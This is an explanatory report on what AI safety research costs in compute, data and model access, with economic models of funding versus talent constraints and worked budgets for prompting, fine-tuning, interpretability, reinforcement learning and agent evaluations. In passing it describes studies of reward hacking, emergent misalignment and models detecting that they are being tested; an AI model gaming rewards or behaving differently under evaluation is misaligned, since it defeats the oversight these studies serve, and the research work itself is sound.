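# Compute and Data Spending in AI Safety Research, and Whether It Creates a Funding Bottleneck

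## What would it mean for AI safety research to be short of money?

AI safety research studies how artificial intelligence (AI) systems can go wrong or do harm, and how to prevent it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, divides the technical part of the field into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling those systems in use, and preparing society for the failures that still happen. This work requires researchers, compute (the computing power used to train, run or study AI models), and data, some of which people must be paid to write or label. It also requires access to models, because nobody can examine a model whose owner keeps it private. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, which surveys donors and was updated in January 2025, notes that staff,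 compute, equipment and office space all require funding. People have debated whether the field has too little funding, but in the past they mostly had salaries in mind.

### What the computing is for, and how companies charge for it

A model requires compute at three stages, of which initial training is the most expensive. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this stage uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and the resources to build a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Few safety researchers pay for training at this scale. They usually start with a model that someone else has trained.

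Fine-tuning is further training of such a model on a narrower set of examples, or with rewards and penalties for its outputs. A safety researcher might use it to train a bad habit into a model and then check whether a test detects it. The *International AI Safety Report* describes fine-tuning as needing a moderate amount of compute and a great deal of human labour, although artificially generated data now replaces some of that labour.

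Running a model, which engineers call inference, also uses compute for every answer. Recent models use more because they generate long intermediate reasoning before they answer. An agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser, repeats this process at each step. An experiment can therefore be expensive even if it involves no training.

What a researcher pays for depends on the seller. Someone who rents chips pays by the GPU-hour, one hour's use of one AI chip, whether or not the chip is busy. Companies that run a model on their own machines usually charge by the token, a fragment of text. Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists separate rates for reading input, generating output and training, with a discount on recently processed input. OpenAI uses both methods, according to its *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API*. It bills ordinary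 fine-tuning by the number of tokens in the training data and fine-tuning with rewards by the hour of training. Doubling the number of test runs therefore roughly doubles a token bill, and a slow experiment on rented chips costs more even if it produces no more text.

### Money or people

People usually describe what a field lacks in terms of marginal value, which is what one more unit of something would add. 80,000 Hours is a career advice charity that grew out of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good. Its article *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015) gave a definition that people still use. Under this definition, a field is talent-constrained if one more paid worker with the right skills would produce much more progress than a donation equal to that worker's salary, and funding-constrained if the donation would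 produce more.

*Talent vs funding constraints* describes two invented organisations that each have ten staff and want to grow. One has $5 million a year but has searched for a year without finding anyone suitable, so it is constrained by talent. The other is constrained by funding. It has under $1 million, just covers its costs, and cannot afford to hire the suitable people who write to it. These labels are relative, because extra funding is still useful in fields where people are the scarcer input, as 80,000 Hours later pointed out in *Think twice before talking about talent gaps*.

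Even a rich organisation may struggle to hire suitable people by raising salaries. In the podcast *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020), Todd argues that a high salary does not make someone care about the problem, and that training takes years, so money is even less effective at filling posts when time is short. Todd also came to think "talent" was too coarse a word, since a field may have plenty of bright graduates but hardly anyone who can supervise them.

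Compute complicates the definition, which compares a worker with that worker's salary. A researcher who needs $200,000 of computing a year costs an employer far more than the salary, and may produce very little without the computing. A field could therefore have able applicants and enough money to pay all their salaries, but still not have enough to buy the computing they need.

### The marginal test

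Economists handle this kind of trade-off with a production function. Let *Y* be the amount of useful research, *L* the labour and *C* the compute:

*Y* = *f*(*L*, *C*)

The marginal product of labour, *MP*<sub>L</sub>, is the extra research that one more researcher yields while compute stays the same. The marginal product of compute, *MP*<sub>C</sub>, is the extra research from one more unit of compute with the same staff. If a researcher costs *w* and a unit of compute costs *r*, the test is to compare

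*MP*<sub>L</sub> / *w* with *MP*<sub>C</sub> / *r*

and to spend the next dollar on whichever is larger. Macmillan's *The Cost-Minimizing Input Combination*, a textbook chapter, works through a case in which an extra worker yields 20 units of output for $10 and an extra machine yields 100 units for $100. The worker gives two units per dollar and the machine one, so the firm should hire. If the rent of the machine drops to $25, the machine gives four units per dollar and the advice reverses, although neither the worker nor the machine has become any more productive. As the firm shifts its spending, diminishing returns pull the two ratios together, and at the point where they meet it has the cheapest mix. (Data could enter the function as a third input. Two are enough to show the test.)

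Suppose a safety team has five researchers and three units of compute. A researcher and a unit of compute each cost $200,000 a year, so their marginal products are directly comparable. If a donor offers another $200,000, should the team hire a sixth researcher or buy a fourth unit of compute?

Suppose researchers and compute substitute for each other easily, because a careful researcher can design small experiments that answer the same questions as large ones. Let *Y* = 2*L* + *C*, where *Y* is research output, *L* is the number of researchers and *C* is units of compute. With five researchers and three units of compute, the team produces 13 units of research. A sixth researcher would raise that to 15 and a fourth unit of compute would raise it to 14, so the team should hire.

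Suppose instead that each researcher needs a full unit of compute to finish anything. Let *Y* = 3 × min(*L*, *C*), where "min" picks the smaller of the two numbers. With five researchers and three units of compute, two researchers are left waiting and the team produces 9 units of output. A sixth researcher would also have to wait, so output would stay at 9, but a fourth unit of compute would raise it to 12.

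| | Inputs substitute easily, 3 units of compute | Fixed proportions, 3 units of compute | Fixed proportions, 8 units of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output now | 13 | 9 | 15 |
| With a sixth researcher | 15 | 9 | 18 |
| With $200,000 more compute | 14 | 12 | 15 |

The last column is included because researchers may be unable to work without compute and still not need to buy more of it. A team of five in the same line of work with eight units of compute already has more than it can use, and needs a sixth researcher instead.

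All this assumes that a suitable sixth researcher exists. If none does, the team in the first column can still spend the donation on compute, which adds one unit of research, half of what the right person would have added. The team in the middle is unaffected because it wanted compute anyway, and it is funding-constrained in the full sense. The team with eight units has no useful way to spend the money, so it is talent-constrained.

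*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) offers evidence on which column of the table resembles actual AI research. It estimates the elasticity of substitution (σ) between compute and staff at four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) from 2014 to 2024. This is the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of compute to staff when wages rise by one per cent relative to the price of compute. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If σ is 0, they work only in fixed proportions, as in the last two columns of the table.

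Whitfill and Wu's first model counts compute in raw units and gives σ = 2.58, which means that compute and research labour substitute easily for each other. Their second model counts the number of experiments a firm could run at close to the size of its largest models. It gives σ = −0.10, which they cannot distinguish from zero, or no substitution. The estimates differ because raw compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, while models grew so fast that a near-full-size experiment became more expensive relative to wages. The estimates are based on 27 observations. Whitfill and Wu also assume that every firm in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio taken from one news report about OpenAI in 2024. They say it is not obvious which model is right. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) nevertheless cites their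 result for the possibility that compute for experiments is a strong complement to research labour.

None of this measures safety research, where the answer probably differs from project to project. Work on small models looks more like the first column, and work that needs models near the frontier (the most capable at a given time) looks more like the other two. Low substitutability also doesn't always favour compute. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumes the middle value, σ = 1, but notes that if scientists were harder to replace than that, the best plan might spend more on them.

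### Three kinds of shortage

"AI safety is short of money" can describe three quite different situations.

Being short of money could mean that the whole field has too little. Good projects exist, with people ready to do them, but their combined cost exceeds what all funders together will pay. *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, a post by a member of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, urges funders to aim to spend between $1 billion and $50 billion a year across the field within two to three years. However, it argues that funders have been too cautious with the money they already have. In the comments, one reader calls $100 million a nontrivial fraction of all the money available for reducing the gravest AI risks, and a reply says that funders are not held back by a lack of resources. A shortage of money can also be hard to distinguish from a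 shortage of people. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* notes that donors may hold back because they see few promising projects, which is really a lack of people, and that people may be scarce because nobody paid to train them.

A research team can also have money but be unable to buy the compute or model access it needs. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the company is winding down its fine-tuning service and has closed it to new users. A laboratory that wanted to start fine-tuning OpenAI's models there could not do so, however large its grant. Credits, which are donated or discounted allowances of compute or model use, create the opposite problem. A team may have plenty of credits but be unable to pay a salary, because it can spend them only on compute or model use.

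Finally, individual organisations can run short of money even when the field's total funding is ample. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published evidence on hiring, counts only a few dozen people worldwide who decide on grants for AI safety, and judges that they cannot keep up with the field's needs. A sound proposal can therefore go unfunded because nobody is available to assess it. Money for compute may also arrive at a different time from general funding. Epoch AI's *Support us* page, which lists the research institute's donors, records $600,000 from the foundation Coefficient Giving in July 2026, labelled "Compute budget", and then $22.7 million in general support from the same foundation in October. The July grant met one need at one organisation, and does not show that the field as a whole was short of money.

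### The argument under examination

The claim that compute and data have created a funding bottleneck is best set out as an argument with five premises.

1. **Valuable safety work needs much compute and data.** "Valuable" matters here as much as "much". In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *At what level of compute spending will AI Safety research be cut*, the person who opened it had heard of compute budgets that could use up a high yearly salary within a month, or even days. One reply holds that salaries typically far exceed a $10,000 compute bill, and another that such experiments do not touch the fundamental difficulties at all. At the other extreme, the largest grant proposed in *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* would put $100 million into running automated research and $8 million into everything else.

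2. **The bill will outgrow the money available.** It could do so through larger experiments or through higher prices. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in his newsletter an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel for the second. If one chip could do the work of a human software engineer, Patel reasons, it should rent for more than $250,000 a year, about 15 times the current price, and everyone else who wanted the chip would have to match that.

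3. **Companies and governments will not pay it.** AI companies already run many safety experiments, and the Singapore Consensus calls on public and private bodies to invest more. The premise requires that they leave important work unpaid for.

4. **Cash can buy what is missing.** The chips must be for rent, the models open to study, and the people who produce data available for hire, all soon enough to matter.

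5. **A given donor's cash would not be replaced by another's.** In hiring, Todd argues, the best candidate may be twice as good as the next, so that even someone whom an employer could replace still makes a difference. One donor's dollar is exactly as good as another's. If a large foundation would have paid for the same experiment, the smaller donor has added only what the foundation then does with the money it saved.

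These premises are meant to show that AI safety research is, or soon will be, funding-constrained because of its compute and data costs, so an extra donation would buy important research that would otherwise not happen. For people choosing a career, the argument supports earning to give, taking a well-paid job in order to donate a large part of the income, over doing the research themselves. How strongly it supports this depends on the person because, as Koehler points out to Todd, comparing the two careers assumes that someone would be equally good at both.

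## What does a safety experiment cost?

In one recent safety study, researchers put short questions to existing models, and the computing for the main experiment cost $5.35. Another project trained new models from scratch and had a contract for $476,000. How much compute valuable safety work needs therefore depends on the kind of work and how many times a researcher has to repeat it.

### How a bill is built up

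The compute cost of an experiment on rented chips is the number of GPU-hours multiplied by the hourly price. The usual benchmark is the H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. In mid-October 2026, an index of actual transactions was $2.74 an hour and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Small buyers often pay more than either. IntuitionLabs, which compares providers' price lists, found in the same month that Lambda and Runpod charged $3.99 an hour and Amazon's cloud service charged $6.88.

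*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) estimates that 100 fine-tuning runs of 6,000 examples each, on a model with seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), would take about 80 GPU-hours. At $3.99 an hour, that is $319, or about $3 a run. The estimate is for an older chip, which usually rents for less.

When a seller charges by the token, the cost of an experiment is the number of tokens multiplied by a price that depends heavily on the model. Claude Fable 5.2, one of Anthropic's leading models, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists the same prices for OpenAI's rival model. Thinking Machines charges by the token for training open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Its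 prices range from about $0.40 per million tokens for the cheapest model it lists to $32 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

One run is rarely enough. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so researchers repeat it with different random seeds (the starting numbers that fix those chance choices) to check that a result was not luck. They also try several settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. Then they repeat everything on other models and other data:

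total = cost of one run × datasets × models × settings × seeds × allowance for failed and exploratory runs

The last factor, exploratory runs, is easy to forget because papers often leave it out. The *In-Training Defenses* study used about 1,000 GPU-hours, not counting its preliminary experiments. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), which studied whether the reasoning a model writes down reveals what it is doing, gives an unusually full account of its spending. The study made over 240 training runs, with three seeds per setting, at about $100 each, or roughly $24,000 in total. With exploratory runs, the project cost $40,000 to $50,000, so the experiments in the paper were only about half of the total cost.

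Forecasts of what a single run will cost can also be wrong. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) measured how long academics would need to train models on the chips they have. Estimates based on the manufacturers' specifications were too low by a factor of six, because they assume that a chip never waits for data or memory. Careful tuning made training 4.3 times faster on average, recovering most of the loss, but tuning takes someone's time.

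### Theory and prompting

Theoretical work costs little beyond the researcher's salary. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) develops a mathematical account of a tool for interpreting models and checks it on toy models that take about 30 minutes each on a desktop graphics card. Khandelwal and colleagues put the purchase price of that card at $1,300. Costs rise when theorists test their results on language models. One such test in the sparse autoencoder paper took 24 hours on a data-centre chip, which would cost at most about $100. Anwar and colleagues also prove theorems, and their costs came from the training runs that tested them.

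Prompting means sending text to an existing model and studying the reply. The cost depends on the number of calls, their length and the model's price. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), a study of how emotional language affects models' decisions, spent $5.35 on 16,564 calls to eight small or mid-priced models and about $45 more on follow-up experiments. Each call used fewer than 600 tokens, so the experiment would have been cheap on almost any model. At Claude Fable 5.2's price, the same 9.4 million tokens would cost between $75 and $376, depending on how many were output.

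Experiments on longer texts cost more. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) measures whether models can distinguish a test from real use. A judging model must read the whole conversation again for each question about it, and some experiments involve nine questions. The study estimates that replicating its main experiments would cost $2,627, and that the full set would cost $9,011 at list prices. Providers charge half price for work that can wait in a queue, which would reduce the cost of the full set to $4,505.

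The most expensive prompting study here cost more than a researcher's salary. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) spent about $200,000 on model use without training any models, plus $32,000 on earlier runs not reported in the paper. They tried to make automated audits more realistic. In these audits, one model acts out a scenario to see whether another misbehaves, but the tested model often detects that the scenario is a test. In their main method, the auditing model drafts four candidate actions at each turn. Each draft goes through two rounds of criticism and revision, and the model under test picks the version that looks most like real use. If every draft, critique, revision and comparison takes one call, each turn takes 31 calls instead of the one used in an ordinary audit.

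The extra calls made the audits look more realistic. Ahlqvist and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use. It ranked the audit as more realistic in 26 per cent of pairs, up from 10 per cent without the method. The team made this comparison across 149 scenarios and four models, then ran further experiments on how the gains grow with spending.

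### Fine-tuning

The cost of fine-tuning depends on the amount of training text, the size of the model and, most of all, the number of versions trained. *In-Training Defenses* studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad habit, such as giving poor advice in one field, makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. The study's 1,000 GPU-hours would cost at most about $4,000 at $3.99 an hour.

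Individual training runs are small, but the experiments require many of them. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), another study of emergent misalignment, covers every combination of three subject areas and four kinds of task. Each combination has a well-behaved and a badly behaved version, for a total of 24 datasets with 4,100 training examples each. The study uses these datasets to train three models with between 7 and 14 billion parameters.

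### Why reading a model's internals can be costly

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model, and much of their work has relied on sparse autoencoders. A model passes long lists of numbers, called activations, from layer to layer. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that learns to rewrite each list as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of "features". Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable concept.

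Small-scale safety experiments are cheap. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three models of two to nine billion parameters, using two GPUs for a total of 114 hours. At $3.99 per GPU-hour, those 228 GPU-hours cost about $10 per autoencoder.

Yet Anthropic's 2024 paper *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which extracted features from the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet, said that the set it found was probably incomplete by orders of magnitude. It said that finding all the features, in every layer, would take much more compute than training the model had taken. People have since cited this as evidence that safety research can use almost any amount of compute.

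Some invented numbers show how both can be true. Suppose a model has eight billion parameters and 32 layers, and its activations are lists of 4,096 numbers. An autoencoder needs one table of numbers to translate activations into features and another to translate them back. With *n* features, the two tables hold 2 × 4,096 × *n* parameters. An autoencoder with one million features has 8.2 billion parameters, slightly more than the whole model, and one for each layer brings the total to 262 billion. Training all of them takes about 33 times as much compute per token as training the model did.

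They can make do with far less text, however. If the model trained on five trillion tokens and the dictionaries train on five billion, the dictionaries cost about 3 per cent of the original training. But suppose that a complete set needs 100 times as many features, and ten times as much text so that the rare ones turn up often enough to learn. The bill grows by a factor of 1,000, to about 33 times the cost of training the model. (This leaves out the cost of running the model to produce the activations.)

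Later methods improve on these tools but still have this problem. One alternative, the transcoder, learns to predict the output of a model component from its input. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes training transcoders on up to billions of tokens while the model stays frozen. The dictionary still has to be much larger than the activations it describes, so the estimate for a complete set is similar.

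*Sparse Transformer* (2026) instead builds a model whose components are sparse from the start, so researchers know its true features without extracting them. When the other tools were tested on this model, transcoders ended with an error 3.8 times lower than sparse autoencoders and found features much closer to the true ones. This approach avoids the cost of extraction, but it requires training a new model and doesn't help with models that already exist.

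The 2024 estimate for Claude 3 Sonnet is best read as the price of a complete inventory of the model's features, which most projects do not need. For example, a researcher who wants to know how a model plans a rhyme can find a handful of relevant features, change them, and see whether the output changes as expected. The $10 autoencoder is a better guide to the cost of that kind of work. The 2024 estimate would be more relevant to a safety case that depended on having missed no features.

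### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The researcher pays both to generate the answers and to train the model on them. Safety researchers often use reinforcement learning to study reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task.

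*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studies which weaknesses in a judging model another model learns to exploit. Each main run had 300 steps, with 32 problems per step and eight answers per problem, for a total of 76,800 answers. A run took 4.8 hours on average on a single GPU. When the model discovered a trick that shortened its answers, the run took 2.7 hours, so the cost depended partly on what the model learned. The study used 242 GPU-hours, including 175 for the main experiment and 25 for pilot runs. At $3.99 per GPU-hour, that compute costs less than $1,000.

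Experiments in simulated worlds also need little compute. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested a defence against reward hacking in small grid games and on simulated robots, and its main experiments took about 20 GPU-days. The defence added to that total, because checking for suspicious rewards made training on the robots 1.8 to 4.2 times slower.

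*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) trained language models on a hosted service. It spent about $4,000 with Thinking Machines on 24 training runs, which took one to ten hours each, and related model use. It spent over $1,000 more on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for jobs such as judging. Training a closed model this way costs more per hour. OpenAI charges $100 an hour to train o4-mini, a 2025 model, and bills separately for any of its models that grade the answers. The $40,000 to $50,000 project by Anwar and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, on a model of modest size. It cost so much more mainly because it made ten times as many runs as the *Prompt Optimization* study.

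### Training from scratch

Some questions concern the initial training itself, so researchers can't answer them by fine-tuning an existing model. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) studies when in that training safety measures should begin, which required training a new model for each starting point. Each model had 1.7 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and took six to seven days to train on 32 H100 chips. That is about 4,600 to 5,400 GPU-hours, or $18,000 to $21,000 at $3.99 per GPU-hour. Fine-tuning one of the finished models took 16 GPU-hours, or $64.

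The $476,000 project, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), tested whether removing dangerous material from a model's training data makes it harder to teach the model that material later. It trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 500 billion tokens of web text, using a cluster of 128 H100s. The contract covered all the initial training runs. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that training a model of the same design on less text would take 32 days on eight H100s, costing about $25,000 at $3.99 per GPU-hour. This suggests that much of the contract money went to training several versions.

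A single run generally costs more as research moves from theory toward training from scratch, but the cost of a whole project is much harder to predict. Ahlqvist and colleagues spent over 200 times as much on prompting as *Which Loopholes Get Found?* would have needed for reinforcement learning at the same hourly price.

### A budget for one fine-tuning study

Suppose a team repeats the design at current prices with 24 datasets and includes a large model. It picks three open-weight models with 8, 27 and 397 billion parameters from the Thinking Machines price list. Each dataset has 4,100 examples averaging 500 tokens, so one pass through it uses 2.05 million tokens. After training, each model writes 1,000 answers of 300 tokens to prompts of 100 tokens. A frontier model priced at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens then judges every answer, using 800 input tokens and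 50 output tokens each time.

| Cost of one run | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | $0.90 | $8.41 | $13.53 |
| Writing 1,000 answers | $0.20 | $1.75 | $2.42 |
| Judging the answers | $8.40 | $8.40 | $8.40 |
| Total | $9.50 | $18.56 | $24.35 |

One dataset on all three models costs about $52. The multipliers do the rest:

| | Runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One dataset, three models | 3 | $52 |
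| All 24 datasets | 72 | $1,258 |
| Three random seeds | 216 | $3,773 |
| Four training settings | 864 | $15,093 |
| As much again for failed and exploratory runs | 1,728 | $30,186 |

The doubling in the last row is based on the experience of Anwar and colleagues. A team that knows its methods well might need a smaller increase, and could also drop most of the settings once it has found a good one.

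Nearly half of the $30,000 pays for judging. The half-price rate for queued work would cut the total by about $7,000. Having the judge write 500 tokens of reasoning before each verdict would raise the total to $61,000. Adding Kimi K3.1 Pro as a fourth model would cost another $47,000, more than the other three combined.

The choice of supplier matters less for the small model. Huynh (2026), in *Tinker Model Pricing*, a post on the cloud company Beam's blog, puts Thinking Machines' prices for small models at two to four times the cost of renting chips directly. But training and running the 8-billion-parameter model costs only about $1 a run in this budget, so renting chips would save a few hundred dollars at most, and somebody would have to set them up.

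If a researcher again costs $200,000 a year, the $30,000 study costs 15 per cent of a year's employment. If the study takes one researcher six months, compute makes up about a quarter of the project's $130,000 total. Two such studies a year would add $60,000 to the cost of employing that person, which is a serious expense for a small organisation but well below the salary.

Ahlqvist and colleagues spent $232,000 on compute, or about $26,000 for each of the paper's nine authors. If each author worked on the paper for two months, their time would have cost $300,000 in total, at $200,000 a year each. Compute can therefore cost more than one researcher's annual salary and still cost less than the project's labour.

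### How funders size compute grants

Funders set the size of a grant largely by what it has to support. In 2025 the foundation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months through *A Call for AI Safety Research*. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million. At the small end, an applicant could ask for research expenses alone, including model use, cloud computing and payments to companies that produce human data. Larger grants could cover salaries and expenses for a project of six months to two years, a new academic laboratory, or the founding of a research organisation.

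The fine-tuning study above would fit within the smallest typical grant. A project like *Deep Ignorance* would need nearly ten times that grant for its computing contract, which is still modest within the range. Open Philanthropy also described the call as partly an experiment to gauge demand for funding, and encouraged people to apply even if they were unsure they would accept a grant.

Companies can give compute directly. In August 2026, Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on open-weight models. A full grant would pay for about 55,000 of the training runs in the budget above on the 8-billion-parameter model, but only about 760 on Kimi K3.1 Pro. The credits cannot be used for a judge model from Anthropic or OpenAI, so a team with a full grant would still need about $14,500 in cash for the judging in this budget,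 unless it switched to an open-weight judge and checked that the verdicts were as good.

### Is useful work cheap, or does cheap work get done?

Prompting, fine-tuning, interpretability and reinforcement learning have all produced studies with computing costs below $10,000, which is 5 per cent of the $200,000 cost of a researcher. Someone who thinks that most useful safety work is cheap can cite these studies, and a funder who looked only at them would conclude that the field needs people and that compute is a minor expense.

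Published papers come from researchers who could afford to do the work. Experiments that nobody could pay for don't appear in the literature, so the typical cost of published studies is a poor guide to the cost of the most valuable ones. In a 2024 survey of 50 academic AI researchers by Khandelwal and colleagues, 85 per cent had no budget for cloud computing, and most said they would run more expensive experiments if they had the hardware. The sample was small and covered AI research in general rather than safety in particular, and wanting a larger experiment does not show that it would be worth its price. Still, the survey is direct evidence that cost was shaping what researchers did.

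Cost limits well-funded work too. Ahlqvist and colleagues had a large budget, but to save money they used only 50 of their 149 scenarios to study how results change with spending.

Cheap experiments can also lead to the wrong conclusion. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open-weight models for emergent misalignment and found it consistently in only two, both from families with more than 200 billion parameters. The effect tended to be more severe in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67, though 12 models is a small sample. A team that could afford only small models might have concluded that the problem hardly exists. Small models can still be useful, and other teams study the effect in models of seven to 14 billion parameters, but they are a poor guide to how severe it becomes in larger ones.

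The worked budget suggests that this kind of study can afford a large model. Training the 397-billion-parameter model costs 15 times as much per token as training the smallest, but judging costs the same for both, so a complete run costs only about 2.6 times as much. Researchers who still fine-tune only small models in 2026 may do so more from habit, or because they lack credits or engineering experience, than because a large model is too expensive.

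Funding limits some kinds of safety research more than others. A capable researcher can do a respectable study with a few tens of thousands of dollars for most prompting and fine-tuning work, and adding another such researcher is probably more useful than giving existing researchers a larger compute budget. Money matters much more for pretraining experiments, large sets of reinforcement learning runs, exhaustive interpretability, and audits that improve with every extra model call. These experiments are also the most likely to be missing from the published record.

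### Do falling prices lower the bill?

Compute sometimes gets more expensive. The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, and on-demand chips had sold out. List prices were still rising in the autumn, with Runpod's going from $3.29 to $3.99 between August and October, according to IntuitionLabs. The market seemed to be turning by late November, when The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply.

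Average rental prices also mask opposite trends for new and old chips. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* found that the median hourly price of the newest group rose from $2.12 to $5.45 between October 2024 and November 2026, while that of the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06. Part of the rise is probably due to more expensive chips entering the listings. Even so, researchers pay less than they did two years ago if they can work on old chips, and more if they need the latest.

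Frontier models have recently become cheaper to use. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic cut its prices by 20 per cent, which Forlini (2026) linked to a price war in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*. Eight days later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at the same price.

A lower price may not reduce the bill, because researchers may respond by using more. If the price of tokens falls by 20 per cent and a team uses 25 per cent more of them, it spends the same as before. Across the industry, growth in use has more than offset any savings. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that spending on compute grows fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Those totals include serving customers and training commercial models, so they do not show that safety teams' spending follows the same pattern.

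How a safety project responds to lower prices depends largely on whether its question requires a fixed amount of work. The *Paradox of Robustness* experiment used a fixed list of prompts, so there was little reason to buy more answers once those prompts had been run. Ahlqvist and colleagues, by contrast, found that audits of all four models became more realistic as they spent more on each one. A 20 per cent price cut would have saved their project about $46,000 or paid for a quarter more auditing, and their results are a reason to choose more auditing.

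## Why has testing AI agents become expensive?

Ahlqvist and colleagues spent the $232,000 on running tests, and much safety work now consists of running tests. To find out whether a model can break into a computer network, or whether it will cheat at a task when cheating is easier, researchers have to let it try, and each try takes many steps.

### From questions to tasks

A question-and-answer test sends the model one prompt per question and marks the reply, but even these tests could be expensive. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an analysis from the EvalEval Coalition, puts the cost of Stanford's 2022 HELM project at roughly $100,000 for 30 models and 42 sets of questions. Reasoning models then raised the cost of each question by producing more tokens. On seven popular tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o produced about 5.5 million tokens, while its reasoning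 model o1 produced over 44 million. Testing o1 cost $2,767, according to *Benchmarking Costs Climb*.

An agent test sets the model a job, such as fixing a fault in a program, and connects it to software that lets it act. This software, the scaffold, passes the model's commands to a browser or command line, returns the results, and manages what the model can see of its earlier work. One complete attempt at one task is a rollout. The cost of testing one agent is

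cost = price per token × tokens per step × steps per task × tasks × repeats

The number of steps affects cost more than it appears to in the formula, because tokens per step also grow as the job goes on. A model retains nothing between steps, so the scaffold usually sends it the whole record of the job each time. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens to the record. Over 50 steps the model processes 2.55 million tokens, which cost about $20 at Claude Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million. Over 100 steps it processes 10.1 million, for about $81, so doubling the steps roughly quadruples the cost. Discounts on recently processed text reduce the cost, as do scaffolds that replace old steps with a summary.

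### What published tests have cost

The fullest public accounts of these costs come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton-led project that runs many agents through the same tests. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) report in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that they ran 21,730 rollouts with nine models on nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) for about $40,000, or $1.84 per rollout. An evaluation cost an average of $13 on ScienceAgentBench, the cheapest benchmark, but over $450 on Online Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on live websites. The team skipped one model on Online Mind2Web because they expected the evaluation to cost about $20,000.

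The Hugging Face analysis lists what it costs to put one agent through a whole test once:

| Test | Tasks | Cost of one pass |
|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | 50 customer-service requests | $0.31 to $180 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 faults in real software | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA | 165 questions that require web search and other tools | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| MLE-Bench | 75 machine-learning competitions | about $5,500 |
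| PaperBench | 20 research papers to replicate | about $9,500 |

The last two, MLE-Bench and PaperBench, cost more partly because the agent itself needs GPUs to train models or run experiments. In MLE-Bench, the agent gets a GPU for 24 hours per competition, or 1,800 GPU-hours in all, and GPU rental makes up about half the bill. PaperBench costs about $400 in model fees per paper, or $8,000 for all 20. Another model then grades the work against 8,316 criteria for $1,320, and GPU rental makes up the rest of the cost. Many groups could not afford the full test, so OpenAI, which built it, also offers a version without the experiments for less than half the price.

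Differences in model prices explain part of the spread in cost within each test. In 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 cost 150 times as much per input token as Gemini 2.0 Flash. The choice of scaffold also affects cost. The Hugging Face analysis cites a $22,000 set of runs by a project called Exgentic, in which the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold between agent set-ups. It treats scaffold choice as a main cause. Kapoor and colleagues found a ninefold gap on Online Mind2Web, where two agents with accuracy within two percentage points of each other cost $171 and $1,577. Those agents used different models as well as different scaffolds, so the comparison does not isolate the scaffold's effect.

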